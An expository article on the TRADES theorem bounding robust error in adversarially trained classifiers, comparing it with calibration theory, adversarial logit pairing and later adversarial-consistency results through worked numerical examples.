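# What the TRADES bound on robust error guarantees, and what it does not

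## Natural error, robust error and surrogate losses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier puts it in the wrong class. Neural networks are especially prone to such mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training can reach more than 99% accuracy. For comparison, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites a robust method that reaches 71% when an attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

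TRADES is a method for training classifiers to better withstand these attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) proves an upper bound on a classifier's error under attack and models the training objective on that bound. Understanding the theorem requires a few definitions and an older inequality, which three statisticians proved without considering attacks.

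### Errors and optima

The setting is binary classification. An input X and its label Y, either −1 or +1, are drawn jointly from an unknown distribution, and η(x) is the probability that the label is +1 when the input is x. A score function f maps each input to a real number. The classifier predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 otherwise, and a score farther from zero indicates more confidence.

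A score of exactly zero therefore goes to the negative class. Frank uses this convention, as do Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021) in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*. Zhang and colleagues count a zero score as an error whatever the true label. The 2006 inequality below fails in a simple case under their convention, so a zero score means −1 from here on.

An attacker may replace x by any x′ in the perturbation ball B(x, ε), the set of inputs at distance at most ε from x in some chosen norm. This gives three error probabilities:

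- Natural error, R_nat(f), is the probability that f mislabels the unperturbed input X.
- Robust error, R_rob(f), is the probability that some X′ in B(X, ε) receives a label other than Y.
- Boundary error, R_bdy(f), is the probability that f labels X correctly but gives some X′ in B(X, ε) the other label.

A Bayes classifier picks the more likely label at every input, which gives it the lowest natural error of any classifier. It errs at x with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}, and the average of this probability over all inputs is the natural optimum, R*_nat. Where η(x) = 1/2, both labels are equally likely and either choice is optimal, so there can be several Bayes classifiers.

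An adversarial Bayes classifier has the lowest possible robust error, the adversarial optimum R*_rob. Awasthi and colleagues proved that such a classifier exists when the perturbations form a closed ball in a norm. Finding one is harder because whether x counts as an error depends on the labels that f assigns throughout B(x, ε), so the best label at one input depends on the labels at nearby inputs.

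In one dimension, a condition on the densities can partly replace the pointwise rule. Let p₀ and p₁ be the densities of the negative and positive data, and consider a threshold a, with −1 predicted to its left and +1 to its right. If the densities are continuous, a Bayes threshold satisfies p₁(a) = p₀(a). Under attack, moving the threshold slightly to the right makes positive examples near a + ε vulnerable and negative examples near a − ε safe. At an optimum these two effects cancel, which gives the condition Frank works with, p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε), for thresholds more than 2ε apart. This condition is only necessary, so one still has to compare the risks of the candidates that satisfy it.

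The optimal robust error is never below the optimal natural error. Every input belongs to its own perturbation ball, so each mistake that counts towards R_nat(f) also counts towards R_rob(f). Hence R_rob(f) ≥ R_nat(f) ≥ R*_nat for every f, and taking the infimum of R_rob(f) over f gives R*_rob ≥ R*_nat.

Robust error can be much larger than natural error. Zhang and colleagues give an example with inputs uniform on [0, 1], divided into stripes of width ε. All inputs in a stripe have the same label, and the labels alternate between −1 and +1 from stripe to stripe. The Bayes classifier follows the stripes and has natural error 0, but its robust error is 1 because almost every input lies within ε of a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that always answers +1 has natural error 1/2 and robust error 1/2, which they list as the optimal robust error.

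When the stripes come in complete pairs, we can confirm this by pairing each negative input x with the positive input x + ε in the next stripe. If f labels x as +1, it errs on x. If f labels x as −1, the attacker can move x + ε to x, making f err on the positive input. Under attack, f errs on at least one input in each pair, so no classifier has robust error below 1/2. In this example R*_nat = 0 and R*_rob = 1/2.

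### Why training uses a surrogate

Ideally, one would train by minimising the error, which is the average of the 0-1 loss (1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise). This loss is a step function of the score. Its derivative is zero wherever it exists, as Frank (2025) points out in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Zhang and colleagues add that the minimisation is NP-hard in general, even with ε = 0.

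A surrogate loss φ replaces the step function with a sloping one. It takes as input the margin Yf(X), which is positive when the score f(X) has the same sign as the true label Y. Training then minimises the surrogate risk R_φ(f) = E φ(Yf(X)), whose lowest value over all measurable functions is R*_φ. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, φ(α) = max{1 − α, 0}, and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, φ(α) = exp(−α). Taking the largest loss over the inputs X′ in B(X, ε) gives the direct adversarial surrogate, E max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} φ(f(X′)Y).

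The minimiser of the surrogate loss could still be a bad classifier. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) identifies the conditions that rule this out when there is no attacker.

### Calibration and the ψ-transform

Their analysis starts from a single input. If the label is +1 with probability η and the score is α, the expected surrogate loss, or conditional risk, is

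C_η(α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

Let H(η) be the lowest value of C_η(α) over all scores α, and let H⁻(η) be the lowest value over scores with α(2η − 1) ≤ 0, which are zero or have the wrong sign. The loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η other than 1/2, meaning that restricting α to these scores always raises the lowest value.

A convex φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 with a negative slope there, a result also due to Bartlett and colleagues. Being convex and decreasing is not enough. One of their examples is the loss equal to exp(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and to exp(−α) for α > 0, which has a kink at zero. For η = 0.6, the slope of C_η is −1.2 + 0.4 = −0.8 just left of zero and −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 just right of it. The score that minimizes C_η is therefore 0, which means the answer −1. This answer is wrong 60% of the time, while +1 would be wrong only 40% of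 the time.

The ψ-transform records how much a wrong sign costs. Write θ = |2η − 1| for the lead of the likelier label over the other one, and set

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Then ψ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds ψ̃. If the loss is convex and calibrated, ψ̃ is already convex, and zero has the lowest expected loss among scores without the right sign, so the formula simplifies to ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

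For the hinge loss, C_η(α) = 1 + α(1 − 2η) on the interval from −1 to 1, which is a straight line. With η > 1/2 the line falls until α = 1, where its value is 2(1 − η), and beyond that point the conditional risk rises again. So H(η) = 2 min{η, 1 − η}. Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives H = 1 − θ, and since φ(0) = 1,

ψ(θ) = θ.

For the exponential loss, setting the derivative of η exp(−α) + (1 − η) exp(α) to zero gives the best score α = ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). The risk there is H(η) = 2√(η(1 − η)), which equals √(1 − θ²) at η = (1 + θ)/2. Hence

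ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

At η = 0.7, where θ = 0.4, predicting the wrong sign raises the expected hinge loss at least 0.4 above its minimum, but can raise the expected exponential loss by as little as about 0.083.

### The inequality of Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe

For any nonnegative φ, any distribution and any measurable f, Bartlett and colleagues proved that

ψ(R_nat(f) − R*_nat) ≤ R_φ(f) − R*_φ.

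If φ is calibrated, ψ has an inverse, and the inequality becomes a bound on the error:

R_nat(f) ≤ R*_nat + ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ).

The proof starts from the fact that disagreeing with the Bayes classifier at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to the probability of a mistake there. The excess natural error is therefore the average of this quantity over all inputs, counting it as 0 where f and the Bayes classifier agree. Because ψ is convex and ψ(0) = 0, Jensen's inequality shows that ψ of the excess natural error is at most the average of ψ(|2η(x) − 1|), again counting inputs where they agree as 0. By the definition of ψ, ψ(|2η(x) − 1|) is at most H⁻(η(x)) − H(η(x)). Where they disagree, the score of f lacks the right sign, so its conditional surrogate risk is at least H⁻(η(x)) and exceeds the minimum, H(η(x)), by at least ψ(|2η(x) − 1|). The excess conditional risk is nonnegative at the remaining inputs, so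 ψ of the excess natural error is at most the excess surrogate risk.

Whether the inequality holds can depend on how a score of zero is classified. Let η = 1/2 and f = 0 everywhere, and use the hinge loss. The surrogate risk is 1, the lowest possible value, so the right-hand side is 0. If zero is assigned to the negative class, the natural error is 1/2, which equals R*_nat, and the inequality holds. If zero counts as an error for both labels, the natural error is 1 and the inequality fails, because it would require 1/2 ≤ 0.

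Suppose R*_nat = 0.05 and training has brought the surrogate risk to within 0.02 of its optimum. The table shows the guarantee that the conversion then gives for four losses. Bartlett and colleagues derive the transform for the truncated quadratic loss, and Zhang and colleagues list the one for the logistic loss. The last column is a direct calculation.

| Loss | φ(α) | ψ(θ) | Guaranteed ceiling on R_nat(f) |
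|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max{1 − α, 0} | θ | 0.070 |
| Truncated quadratic | (max{1 − α, 0})² | θ² | 0.191 |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−α)) | ½(1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ) + ½(1 + θ) log₂(1 + θ) | 0.216 |
| Exponential | exp(−α) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.249 |

The curved losses give weaker guarantees because their transforms are flat near zero. For small θ the exponential transform is roughly θ²/2, so matching the guarantee from an excess hinge risk of 0.02 requires an excess exponential risk of about 0.0002. Frank cites Frongillo and Waggoner's result that locally strictly convex losses with a Lipschitz bound can achieve at best such a square-root rate.

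The upper bound given by ψ is the tightest that holds uniformly over all distributions and measurable functions, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe note in *Large margin classifiers*, the shorter conference version of the work. It can still be loose for a particular distribution.

### Upper bounds, excess bounds and consistency

The inequality above is easily confused with a simpler one that involves no optimum. If φ(α) ≥ 1 whenever α ≤ 0, the surrogate loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so R_nat(f) ≤ R_φ(f). *Deep learning* (2021) compares the two and classes this simpler upper bound among the "more naive bounds".

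An example shows how the plain upper bound and the excess bound differ. Suppose half the inputs have η = 0.9 and the other half η = 0.4, and f gives every input the score 0.5. Then f always predicts +1, so its natural error is 0.35, while the optimal natural error is 0.25. Its hinge risk is 0.85, and the optimal hinge risk is 0.50. The plain upper bound gives R_nat(f) ≤ 0.85. The excess bound gives R_nat(f) ≤ 0.25 + (0.85 − 0.50) = 0.60, which is closer to the true value of 0.35, but computing it requires knowing both optima.

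The excess bound is sometimes looser than the plain bound. Suppose R*_nat and R*_φ are both zero and the exponential risk is 0.02. The plain bound limits the natural error to 0.02, while the excess bound limits it only to about 0.199, because the excess bound uses ψ, which must also work for noisy distributions.

A surrogate loss φ is consistent for a distribution if R_nat(f_n) tends to R*_nat along every minimising sequence, meaning every sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … whose surrogate risk R_φ(f_n) tends to R*_φ. The definition uses sequences because there may be no single function that attains the optimal surrogate risk. For example, with the exponential loss and η = 1 everywhere, the scores 1, 2, 3, … bring the risk towards zero, but no finite score attains it. Consistency alone does not bound the error of any particular f_n or give a rate of convergence.

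The kinked loss from earlier shows that an upper bound on the natural error does not imply consistency. The loss is at least 1 for all α ≤ 0, so its risk is an upper bound on the natural error. But with η = 0.6 everywhere, the constant score 0 minimises the surrogate risk exactly and gives a natural error of 0.6, when the optimum is 0.4. The bound in this case is 1, which is uninformative because the natural error can never exceed 1.

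An excess bound is stronger because, if ψ(θ) is positive for every θ > 0, the excess natural error must shrink to zero whenever the excess surrogate risk does. Bartlett and colleagues proved that calibration is equivalent to consistency for every distribution. Their result concerns the whole distribution and all measurable functions, so it does not cover the further errors that come from using a finite sample and a restricted class of networks.

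With an attacker present, the target changes from R*_nat to R*_rob. A training objective is adversarially consistent if every sequence of functions that minimises it also drives the robust error to the adversarial optimum. Calibration is no longer enough to guarantee this. According to Frank, for every convex φ there are some distributions on which the direct adversarial surrogate is not adversarially consistent.

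## The TRADES authors' case: a two-term bound on robust error

The TRADES theorem uses calibration only for unaltered inputs. Zhang and colleagues separate the mistakes a classifier makes on unaltered inputs from those that only an attacker can cause. They bound the first kind with the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues and the second with a simpler argument.

### Splitting the robust error

The separation is an exact identity:

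R_rob(f) = R_nat(f) + R_bdy(f).

To prove it, fix an input x with label y and count what this pair adds to each of the three errors.

- If f mislabels x, the pair adds 1 to the natural error. It also adds 1 to the robust error, because the attacker can simply leave x where it is. It adds nothing to the boundary error, which requires a correct label at x.
- If f labels x correctly but gives some x′ in B(x, ε) the other label, the pair adds 1 to the robust error, 1 to the boundary error and nothing to the natural error.
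- If f gives the correct label everywhere in B(x, ε), the pair adds nothing to any of the three.

The two sides are equal in every case, so their averages are also equal. The identity holds for every classifier, every distribution and every ε. It appeals to Zhang and colleagues because a designer can weight the two parts differently, depending on whether they care more about ordinary accuracy or about attacks.

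### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper assumes that φ is nonnegative and calibrated, with φ(0) ≥ 1. For every measurable f, every distribution and every λ > 0, it then asserts two inequalities:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + R_bdy(f)

≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} φ(f(X′)f(X)/λ).

The left-hand side is the robust error of f minus the optimal natural error. The last term on the right is the boundary penalty. It multiplies the score at X by the score at a perturbed input X′, and the product is positive when the two scores have the same sign. The surrogate loss here penalises disagreement between these two scores, instead of the usual disagreement between a score and a label, and λ sets the scale of the comparison.

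The proof starts by subtracting R*_nat from both sides of the decomposition:

R_rob(f) − R*_nat = [R_nat(f) − R*_nat] + R_bdy(f).

The bracketed term is the excess natural error. Since φ is calibrated, the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues bounds this term by ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ), which gives the first line of the theorem. The excess surrogate risk can exceed ψ(1), the largest value ψ takes, and ψ⁻¹ is undefined there. In those cases we can set ψ⁻¹ to 1, because an excess error never exceeds 1.

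The second line only changes the boundary error. This error counts an input only if f labels it correctly, and dropping that requirement can only raise the probability:

R_bdy(f) ≤ Pr[some X′ in B(X, ε) gets a different label from X].

This part of the bound no longer depends on the true label Y, so it also includes inputs that f misclassifies but would classify correctly after a perturbation. These inputs already count towards the natural error, so the bound counts them twice.

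The last step replaces the possible flip by a loss. Suppose X and X′ get different labels. One score is then positive and the other is negative or zero, so f(X′)f(X)/λ ≤ 0. If φ is at least 1 at all such arguments, the largest loss over the ball is at least 1 whenever a flip is possible. It is at least 0 otherwise, because φ is nonnegative. Averaging over X gives

Pr[some X′ in B(X, ε) gets a different label from X] ≤ E max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} φ(f(X′)f(X)/λ),

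which completes the proof. The result is a hybrid. Its ψ⁻¹ term is an excess bound, while the boundary penalty is a plain upper bound.

### A condition missing from the statement

The theorem assumes φ(0) ≥ 1, but the last step of the proof requires φ(α) ≥ 1 for every α ≤ 0. Some calibrated losses satisfy the first condition but not the second, and for these the theorem as stated can fail.

Bartlett and colleagues describe a loss for another purpose that also serves as a test case here. Divided by 4, it equals 1 for every α ≤ 0 except α = −1, where it is 3/4. For positive α it equals 0, except at α = 1, where it is 1/2. The scaled loss φ is nonnegative and calibrated, and φ(0) = 1, so it meets all the stated conditions.

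Suppose two equally likely inputs lie within ε of each other, one always labelled positive and the other always labelled negative. Let f be 2 on the positive input's side of a threshold between them and −2 on the other side, and set λ = 4. Both clean predictions are right, and φ(2) = 0, so the excess surrogate risk is 0. An attacker can flip either prediction, so R_rob(f) = 1, while R*_nat = 0. But f(X′)f(X)/λ is always 1 or −1, and φ is at most 3/4 at both values, so the theorem would require 1 ≤ 3/4.

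Assuming φ(α) ≥ 1 for all α ≤ 0 fixes the problem, and the usual losses satisfy this assumption. A convex calibrated loss lies on or above its tangent at zero, which slopes downwards, so φ(0) ≥ 1 implies φ(α) ≥ 1 for all α ≤ 0. The hinge, exponential and base-2 logistic losses are all of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also list the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(α), which is not convex but satisfies the assumption because it decreases everywhere and equals 1 at zero.

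Bartlett and colleagues proved that any other calibrated loss can be multiplied by a constant so that it is at least 1 at all non-positive arguments. This scaling increases the boundary penalty but leaves the ψ⁻¹ term unchanged, because ψ and the excess surrogate risk grow by the same factor. In the example above, a factor of 4/3 raises the penalty from 3/4 to 1, and the bound then holds with equality. The logistic loss with natural logarithms is only about 0.69 at zero, so its penalty needs a factor of about 1.44.

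### The bound on a small distribution

A worked example shows what each line of the proof adds. The inputs are five points on a line, and ε = 1. The function f(x) equals x between −1 and 1, −1 below that range, and 1 above it.

| Input x | Probability | η(x) | Score f(x) | Can an attacker flip the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1 | no |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | yes |
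| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 | no |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | no |

The natural error of f is 0.17 and the natural optimum is 0.15. The gap of 0.02 comes from x = 5, where f predicts +1 but −1 is more likely. The two inputs near the threshold have total probability 0.2, and f labels them correctly 80% of the time, so the boundary error is 0.16. The robust error is therefore 0.33, which is 0.18 above the natural optimum.

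With the hinge loss, R_φ(f) = 0.40 and R*_φ = 0.30, so calibration bounds the excess natural error by 0.10. The true excess is 0.02. Adding the boundary error of 0.16 gives 0.26, the value of the theorem's first line. If we count every possible flip, whether or not the clean prediction is right, the 0.16 becomes 0.20 and the total rises to 0.30.

With λ = 1, the boundary penalty is 0.25. From x = 0.5 an attacker can reach a score of −0.5, which makes the product −0.25 and the loss 1.25. The same happens at x = −0.5, and at the other three inputs the product is 1 and the loss is 0. The theorem's second line then comes to 0.35, so the robust error is at most 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50, compared with the actual 0.33.

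### An exact formula for the gap

The theorem gives an upper limit on R_rob(f) − R*_nat. An appendix to the TRADES paper also gives its exact value, as Lemma C.6. Let the flip region F be the set of inputs x for which some x′ in B(x, ε) gets a different label from x. Then R_rob(f) − R*_nat is the sum of two parts:

- the average of |2η(X) − 1| over all inputs, counted as 0 unless X lies outside F and f disagrees there with the Bayes classifier;
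- Pr[X ∈ F and the Bayes classifier's label equals Y].

An attacker cannot change f's prediction outside the flip region, so f's excess error there comes only from clean mistakes that the Bayes classifier would have avoided, as in the ordinary theory.

Inside the flip region, f assigns both labels within the ball around x, so whatever Y is, the attacker can find a point where f is wrong. The robust error at x is therefore 1. Without an attacker, the Bayes classifier errs there with probability min{η(x), 1 − η(x)}. The difference is max{η(x), 1 − η(x)}, the probability that the Bayes classifier's label is right. In the five-point example, the two parts are 0.02 and 0.16, which add up to the expected 0.18.

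In the formula, the label f gives to x makes no difference inside the flip region F. Since max{η, 1 − η} is never below 1/2, the robust error exceeds the natural optimum R*_nat by at least half the probability of F. A classifier's robust error can therefore be close to R*_nat only if very few inputs lie near its decision boundary.

This supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation for adversarial examples, which is that models are vulnerable because the data are likely to lie near the decision boundary. They also prove a limit on how far a classifier can reduce this probability. The result covers classifiers that label half of the data positive, on certain symmetric distributions with independent coordinates, including Gaussians. For small ε, the probability that a point lies in the flip region is at least a constant times ε, whatever the shape of the decision boundary. On Gaussian data, a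 straight boundary gives the lowest probability.

### From the bound to a training objective

Because the theorem holds for every f, one can search for an f that makes its right-hand side small. The constant R*_φ does not depend on f, so it drops out of the search. Zhang and colleagues also leave out ψ⁻¹, "for simplicity of implementation", and obtain the margin form of TRADES:

min_f E{ φ(f(X)Y) + max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ) }.

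The φ(f(X)Y) term rewards correct predictions on clean inputs. The boundary penalty pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues write that λ should approximately reflect the effect of ψ⁻¹, set the trade-off between natural and boundary error, and keep the surrogate close to the boundary error it replaces. They choose its value by experiment.

With the hinge or sigmoid loss the omission changes nothing, since ψ⁻¹(v) = v. The objective and the bound then differ only by a constant and have the same minimisers. With a curved loss they can disagree. Suppose η = 0.9 everywhere, and compare two functions that give every input the same score, 1.18 in one case and 1.36 in the other. With the exponential loss and λ = 0.8, direct calculation gives:

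| Constant score | Excess surrogate risk | ψ⁻¹ of the excess | Boundary penalty | TRADES objective | Right-hand side of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.175 | 0.777 | 0.238 |
| 1.36 | 0.021 | 0.202 | 0.099 | 0.720 | 0.301 |

The training objective is lower at a score of 1.36, but the theorem gives a better guarantee at 1.18. For the exponential loss, ψ⁻¹ rises very steeply near zero, so a small excess surrogate risk adds far more to the bound than to the objective. Both functions predict +1 everywhere, so the choice between them changes no labels here. But the example shows that TRADES with a curved loss and a fixed λ need not minimise the bound it is derived from.

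In the margin form, λ is inside φ and divides the product of two scores, so the penalty depends on f and λ only through f/√λ. Doubling every score has the same effect on the penalty as dividing λ by four.

When λ is very large, the argument of φ is close to zero for any moderate scores, so the penalty is close to φ(0) whatever labels f assigns, and training mainly fits the clean data. When λ is very small, the penalty nearly vanishes wherever the scores in a ball share a sign and stay away from zero, if φ tends to zero for large arguments. With the hinge or exponential loss, a sign change between scores that are not near zero then produces a very large penalty. According to Zhang and colleagues, the solution on the striped distribution moves from the Bayes classifier to the always-positive one as λ falls from infinity to zero.

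In practice, training replaces both expectations with averages over a finite sample, and Zhang and colleagues leave analyzing this step to future work.

### The case against the direct adversarial surrogate

The obvious alternative is standard adversarial training, which minimises E max φ(f(X′)Y). Zhang and colleagues accept that this quantity is an upper bound on the robust error, but they object that the bound may be loose on complex problems and may not capture the trade-off between natural and robust error.

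The five-point example supports the TRADES authors' claim about tightness. The direct adversarial surrogate with the hinge loss bounds the robust error at 0.58, while the TRADES bound gives 0.50. The direct surrogate is larger because it includes all the hinge loss from noisy labels, even the part that no function could avoid, whereas the TRADES bound subtracts R*_φ and adds back only R*_nat.

The TRADES bound can also exceed the direct surrogate. If every label is +1 and f gives every input a score of 0.5, the direct surrogate is 0.5, while the TRADES bound with λ = 1 is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. The boundary penalty adds to the bound when scores are low, even where no flip is possible.

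An upper bound on the robust error is a guarantee, so their claim in an appendix that such defences lack theoretical guarantees needs some qualification. TRADES adds a bound that starts from a stated optimum, R*_nat. Zhang and colleagues support it with a separate theorem that the bound is tight in the worst case and with a numerical check on handwritten digits.

Their case is stronger on the trade-off. The direct surrogate has no setting for shifting weight between natural and robust accuracy except ε, and changing ε also changes the attack. TRADES has λ for this. In experiments with the multi-class version on CIFAR-10, lowering λ reduced natural accuracy and raised robust accuracy, as the two-term picture suggests.

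TRADES also needs fewer labels, because its boundary penalty compares f(X′) with f(X) and can be estimated without Y. Labelled data are often scarce while unlabelled data are plentiful, and Zhang and colleagues point out that extra unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the penalty. The direct surrogate cannot use unlabelled inputs, because it needs the true label of every attacked input.

Penalties for robustness existed before 2019. Zhang and colleagues list some that compare the prediction on an attacked input with the true label, others that act on gradients, and others that replace the attack with random Gaussian noise. They write that none of these came with theoretical guarantees.

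### The comparison with adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) had already compared clean and attacked predictions in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They trained networks to give an image and its attacked version similar logits, which are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities.

In the binary notation of Zhang and colleagues, the method first looks for the X′ in B(X, ε) that maximises φ(f(X′)Y). It then updates f to reduce

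E{ αφ(f(X′)Y) + (1 − α)φ(f(X)Y) + ‖f(X) − f(X′)‖₂/λ },

where α, between 0 and 1, weights attacked against clean examples. TRADES chooses X′ differently, as the perturbation that disagrees most with the network's own prediction. It also replaces the distance between the two scores by the calibrated loss of their product.

The proof needs this second change because a term can bound the probability of a flip only if it is at least 1 at every flip, and a distance between scores can be smaller than that. If the scores at X and X′ are 0.1 and −0.1, the label changes but the distance is only 0.2. If the scores are 5 and 3, the label stays the same but the distance is 2, so logit pairing penalises the harmless change ten times as heavily. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the TRADES penalty is 1.01 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

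A network can also easily lower a distance penalty by shrinking all its logits by a common factor, which reduces every distance without changing any label. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) treats logit pairing as a constraint on the logits themselves and factors this common scale out of them. Shrinking all scores has a different effect on the TRADES penalty. It increases the hinge penalty at inputs where no flip is possible, unless that penalty is already zero and stays there.

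Zhang and colleagues say the pairing term has no theoretical guarantee, which is fair for that term alone. The full objective does bound the robust error when α > 0, if φ is at least 1 on non-positive arguments and the attack finds the true maximum. This guarantee comes entirely from the adversarial training loss. The other terms, including the pairing term, are nonnegative, so R_rob(f) is at most the objective divided by α.

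By then, the experimental results for logit pairing were also in doubt. Kannan and colleagues had reported the best defence so far against a standard gradient attack. Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network trained this way and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. They used targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen wrong class, as in the original claim. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, especially when combined with adversarial training, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

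### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

TRADES had its first public success in a competition at the NeurIPS 2018 conference. The organisers and winners describe it in a chapter, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020). Contestants submitted either image classifiers or attacks, and the organisers ran them against each other on small photographs in 200 classes. An attack could query a classifier up to 1,000 times per image and saw only the predicted class. For each test image, the organisers took the size of the smallest perturbation with which any of the five best attacks fooled the classifier. The classifier's score was the median of these sizes.

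A team that included Zhang, from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Petuum, won the track for robust classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report that they beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean perturbation size, but the official score used the median.

The winning entry combined three networks trained separately with the multi-class version of TRADES. In the organisers' tests, it withstood the winning attacks better than a baseline trained with adversarial logit pairing. But the baseline was a single network, so the improvement could have come from the TRADES penalty, from combining three models, or from both.

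## The consistency theorists' case: measure against the adversarial optimum

The TRADES theorem limits how far robust error can exceed the natural optimum. Since 2020 several theorists have asked instead for a bound on the gap between robust error and the adversarial optimum, R_rob(f) − R*_rob.

Most of their results concern the direct adversarial surrogate. Write it as

A_φ(f) = E max_{X′ ∈ B(X, ε)} φ(f(X′)Y),

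and let A*_φ be its lowest value over all measurable functions. The guarantee they want has the form

R_rob(f) − R*_rob ≤ Φ(A_φ(f) − A*_φ),

where Φ(v) tends to zero as v does. Such a bound would make φ adversarially consistent.

For ε = 0, the inequality of Bartlett and colleagues is a bound of this kind. Its proof treats one input at a time, which works because the score at one input does not affect the loss at another. Under attack, the score at x can affect the worst-case loss of every input within ε of x, so the argument no longer applies.

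### The fair-coin ball

A small example shows that minimizing a convex surrogate can leave the robust error far from its minimum. Frank traces the example to *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022).

Suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the closed ball of radius ε around the origin, and each label is a fair coin flip. Then η = 1/2 everywhere, and every classifier has natural error 1/2. A constant classifier also has robust error 1/2, because no perturbation changes its output. Hence R*_rob = 1/2.

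Now consider the functions

f_n(x) = 1/n for x ≠ 0, and f_n(0) = −1/n.

Every input lies within ε of the centre, so an attacker can move any positive example to the centre, where f_n outputs −1. f_n already misclassifies negative examples away from the centre as +1 without any perturbation. The robust error of f_n is therefore 1 for every n.

Let φ be convex and non-increasing. For either label, the worst score the attacker can find has the wrong sign and a magnitude of 1/n, so A_φ(f_n) = φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. No function can have an adversarial loss below φ(0), because an attack never lowers the loss, and even without one a score α has expected loss ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α), which is at least φ(0) by convexity. So A*_φ = φ(0), and the f_n form a minimising sequence whose robust error is always 1.

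| Function | Natural error | Robust error | A_φ, hinge loss | A_φ, exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.543 |
| f₁₀ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.105 |
| f₁₀₀₀ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
| lowest possible value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

With the exponential loss, the surrogate even ranks f₁₀₀₀ ahead of the constant score 1, which has half the robust error. The natural error is optimal in every row, so calibration for natural error cannot detect the problem. All of the excess is boundary error. (With the hinge loss, TRADES does favour the constant score 1 over f_n, because its boundary penalty is above 1 for f_n and below 1 for the constant.)

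The ball's labels are pure noise, but the same failure occurs with noiseless labels in the striped distribution of Zhang and colleagues, if its stripes come in complete pairs. If the positive stripes get the score 1/n and the negative stripes −1/n, the surrogate is again φ(−1/n), because almost every input is within ε of an opposite stripe.

Pairing the stripes as before shows that the minimum of the direct surrogate is again φ(0). The attacker can give a negative input x and its positive partner x + ε the same score f(x), so their average worst-case loss is at least ½φ(f(x)) + ½φ(−f(x)) ≥ φ(0). The striped scores are therefore a minimising sequence for the direct surrogate, but they define the Bayes classifier, whose robust error is 1 although the optimal robust error is 1/2.

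### Calibration under attack

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) opened this line of work with *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*. They studied linear classifiers f(x) = θ·x with θ of length 1, so |f(x)| is the distance from x to the decision boundary. An attacker can cause a mistake whenever the margin yf(x) is at most ε. A good surrogate must therefore discourage all scores between −ε and ε, as well as larger scores of the wrong sign.

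Where labels are uncertain, a convex loss instead favors scores inside the vulnerable band. At η = 1/2, its expected value is lowest at a score of zero, the middle of the band. Bao and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated for the robust error of linear classifiers. In one of their illustrations, the best linear classifier under a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of the points close enough to the boundary for the attacker to push them across. Under a shifted ramp loss, which is non-convex because it levels off for bad mistakes, only 1.2% were that close.

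Their paper also claimed that calibration is sufficient for consistency. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) refuted this in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. In one experiment they placed points on the unit circle and allowed perturbations of up to about 0.71. The best linear classifier had a robust error of 0.500, but minimising any of four surrogates gave about 0.526, even though two of them were calibrated. Bao and colleagues withdrew the claim in a corrigendum, which also corrects their definition of calibration and keeps the negative result on convex losses.

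Awasthi and colleagues also went beyond linear models, proving that the direct adversarial surrogate with a convex, non-increasing φ is not calibrated for neural networks or for the class of all measurable functions. They suggest that this may explain why networks are so much less accurate under attack than on clean inputs. The theorem gives only weak support for that explanation, since showing that calibration fails at η = 1/2 does not show that real image data produce the failure.

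Their abstract also claims that no continuous surrogate is adversarially consistent without assumptions about the data, but the theorem behind this claim covers only consistency within the class of linear models. Over all measurable functions, some continuous surrogates are adversarially consistent.

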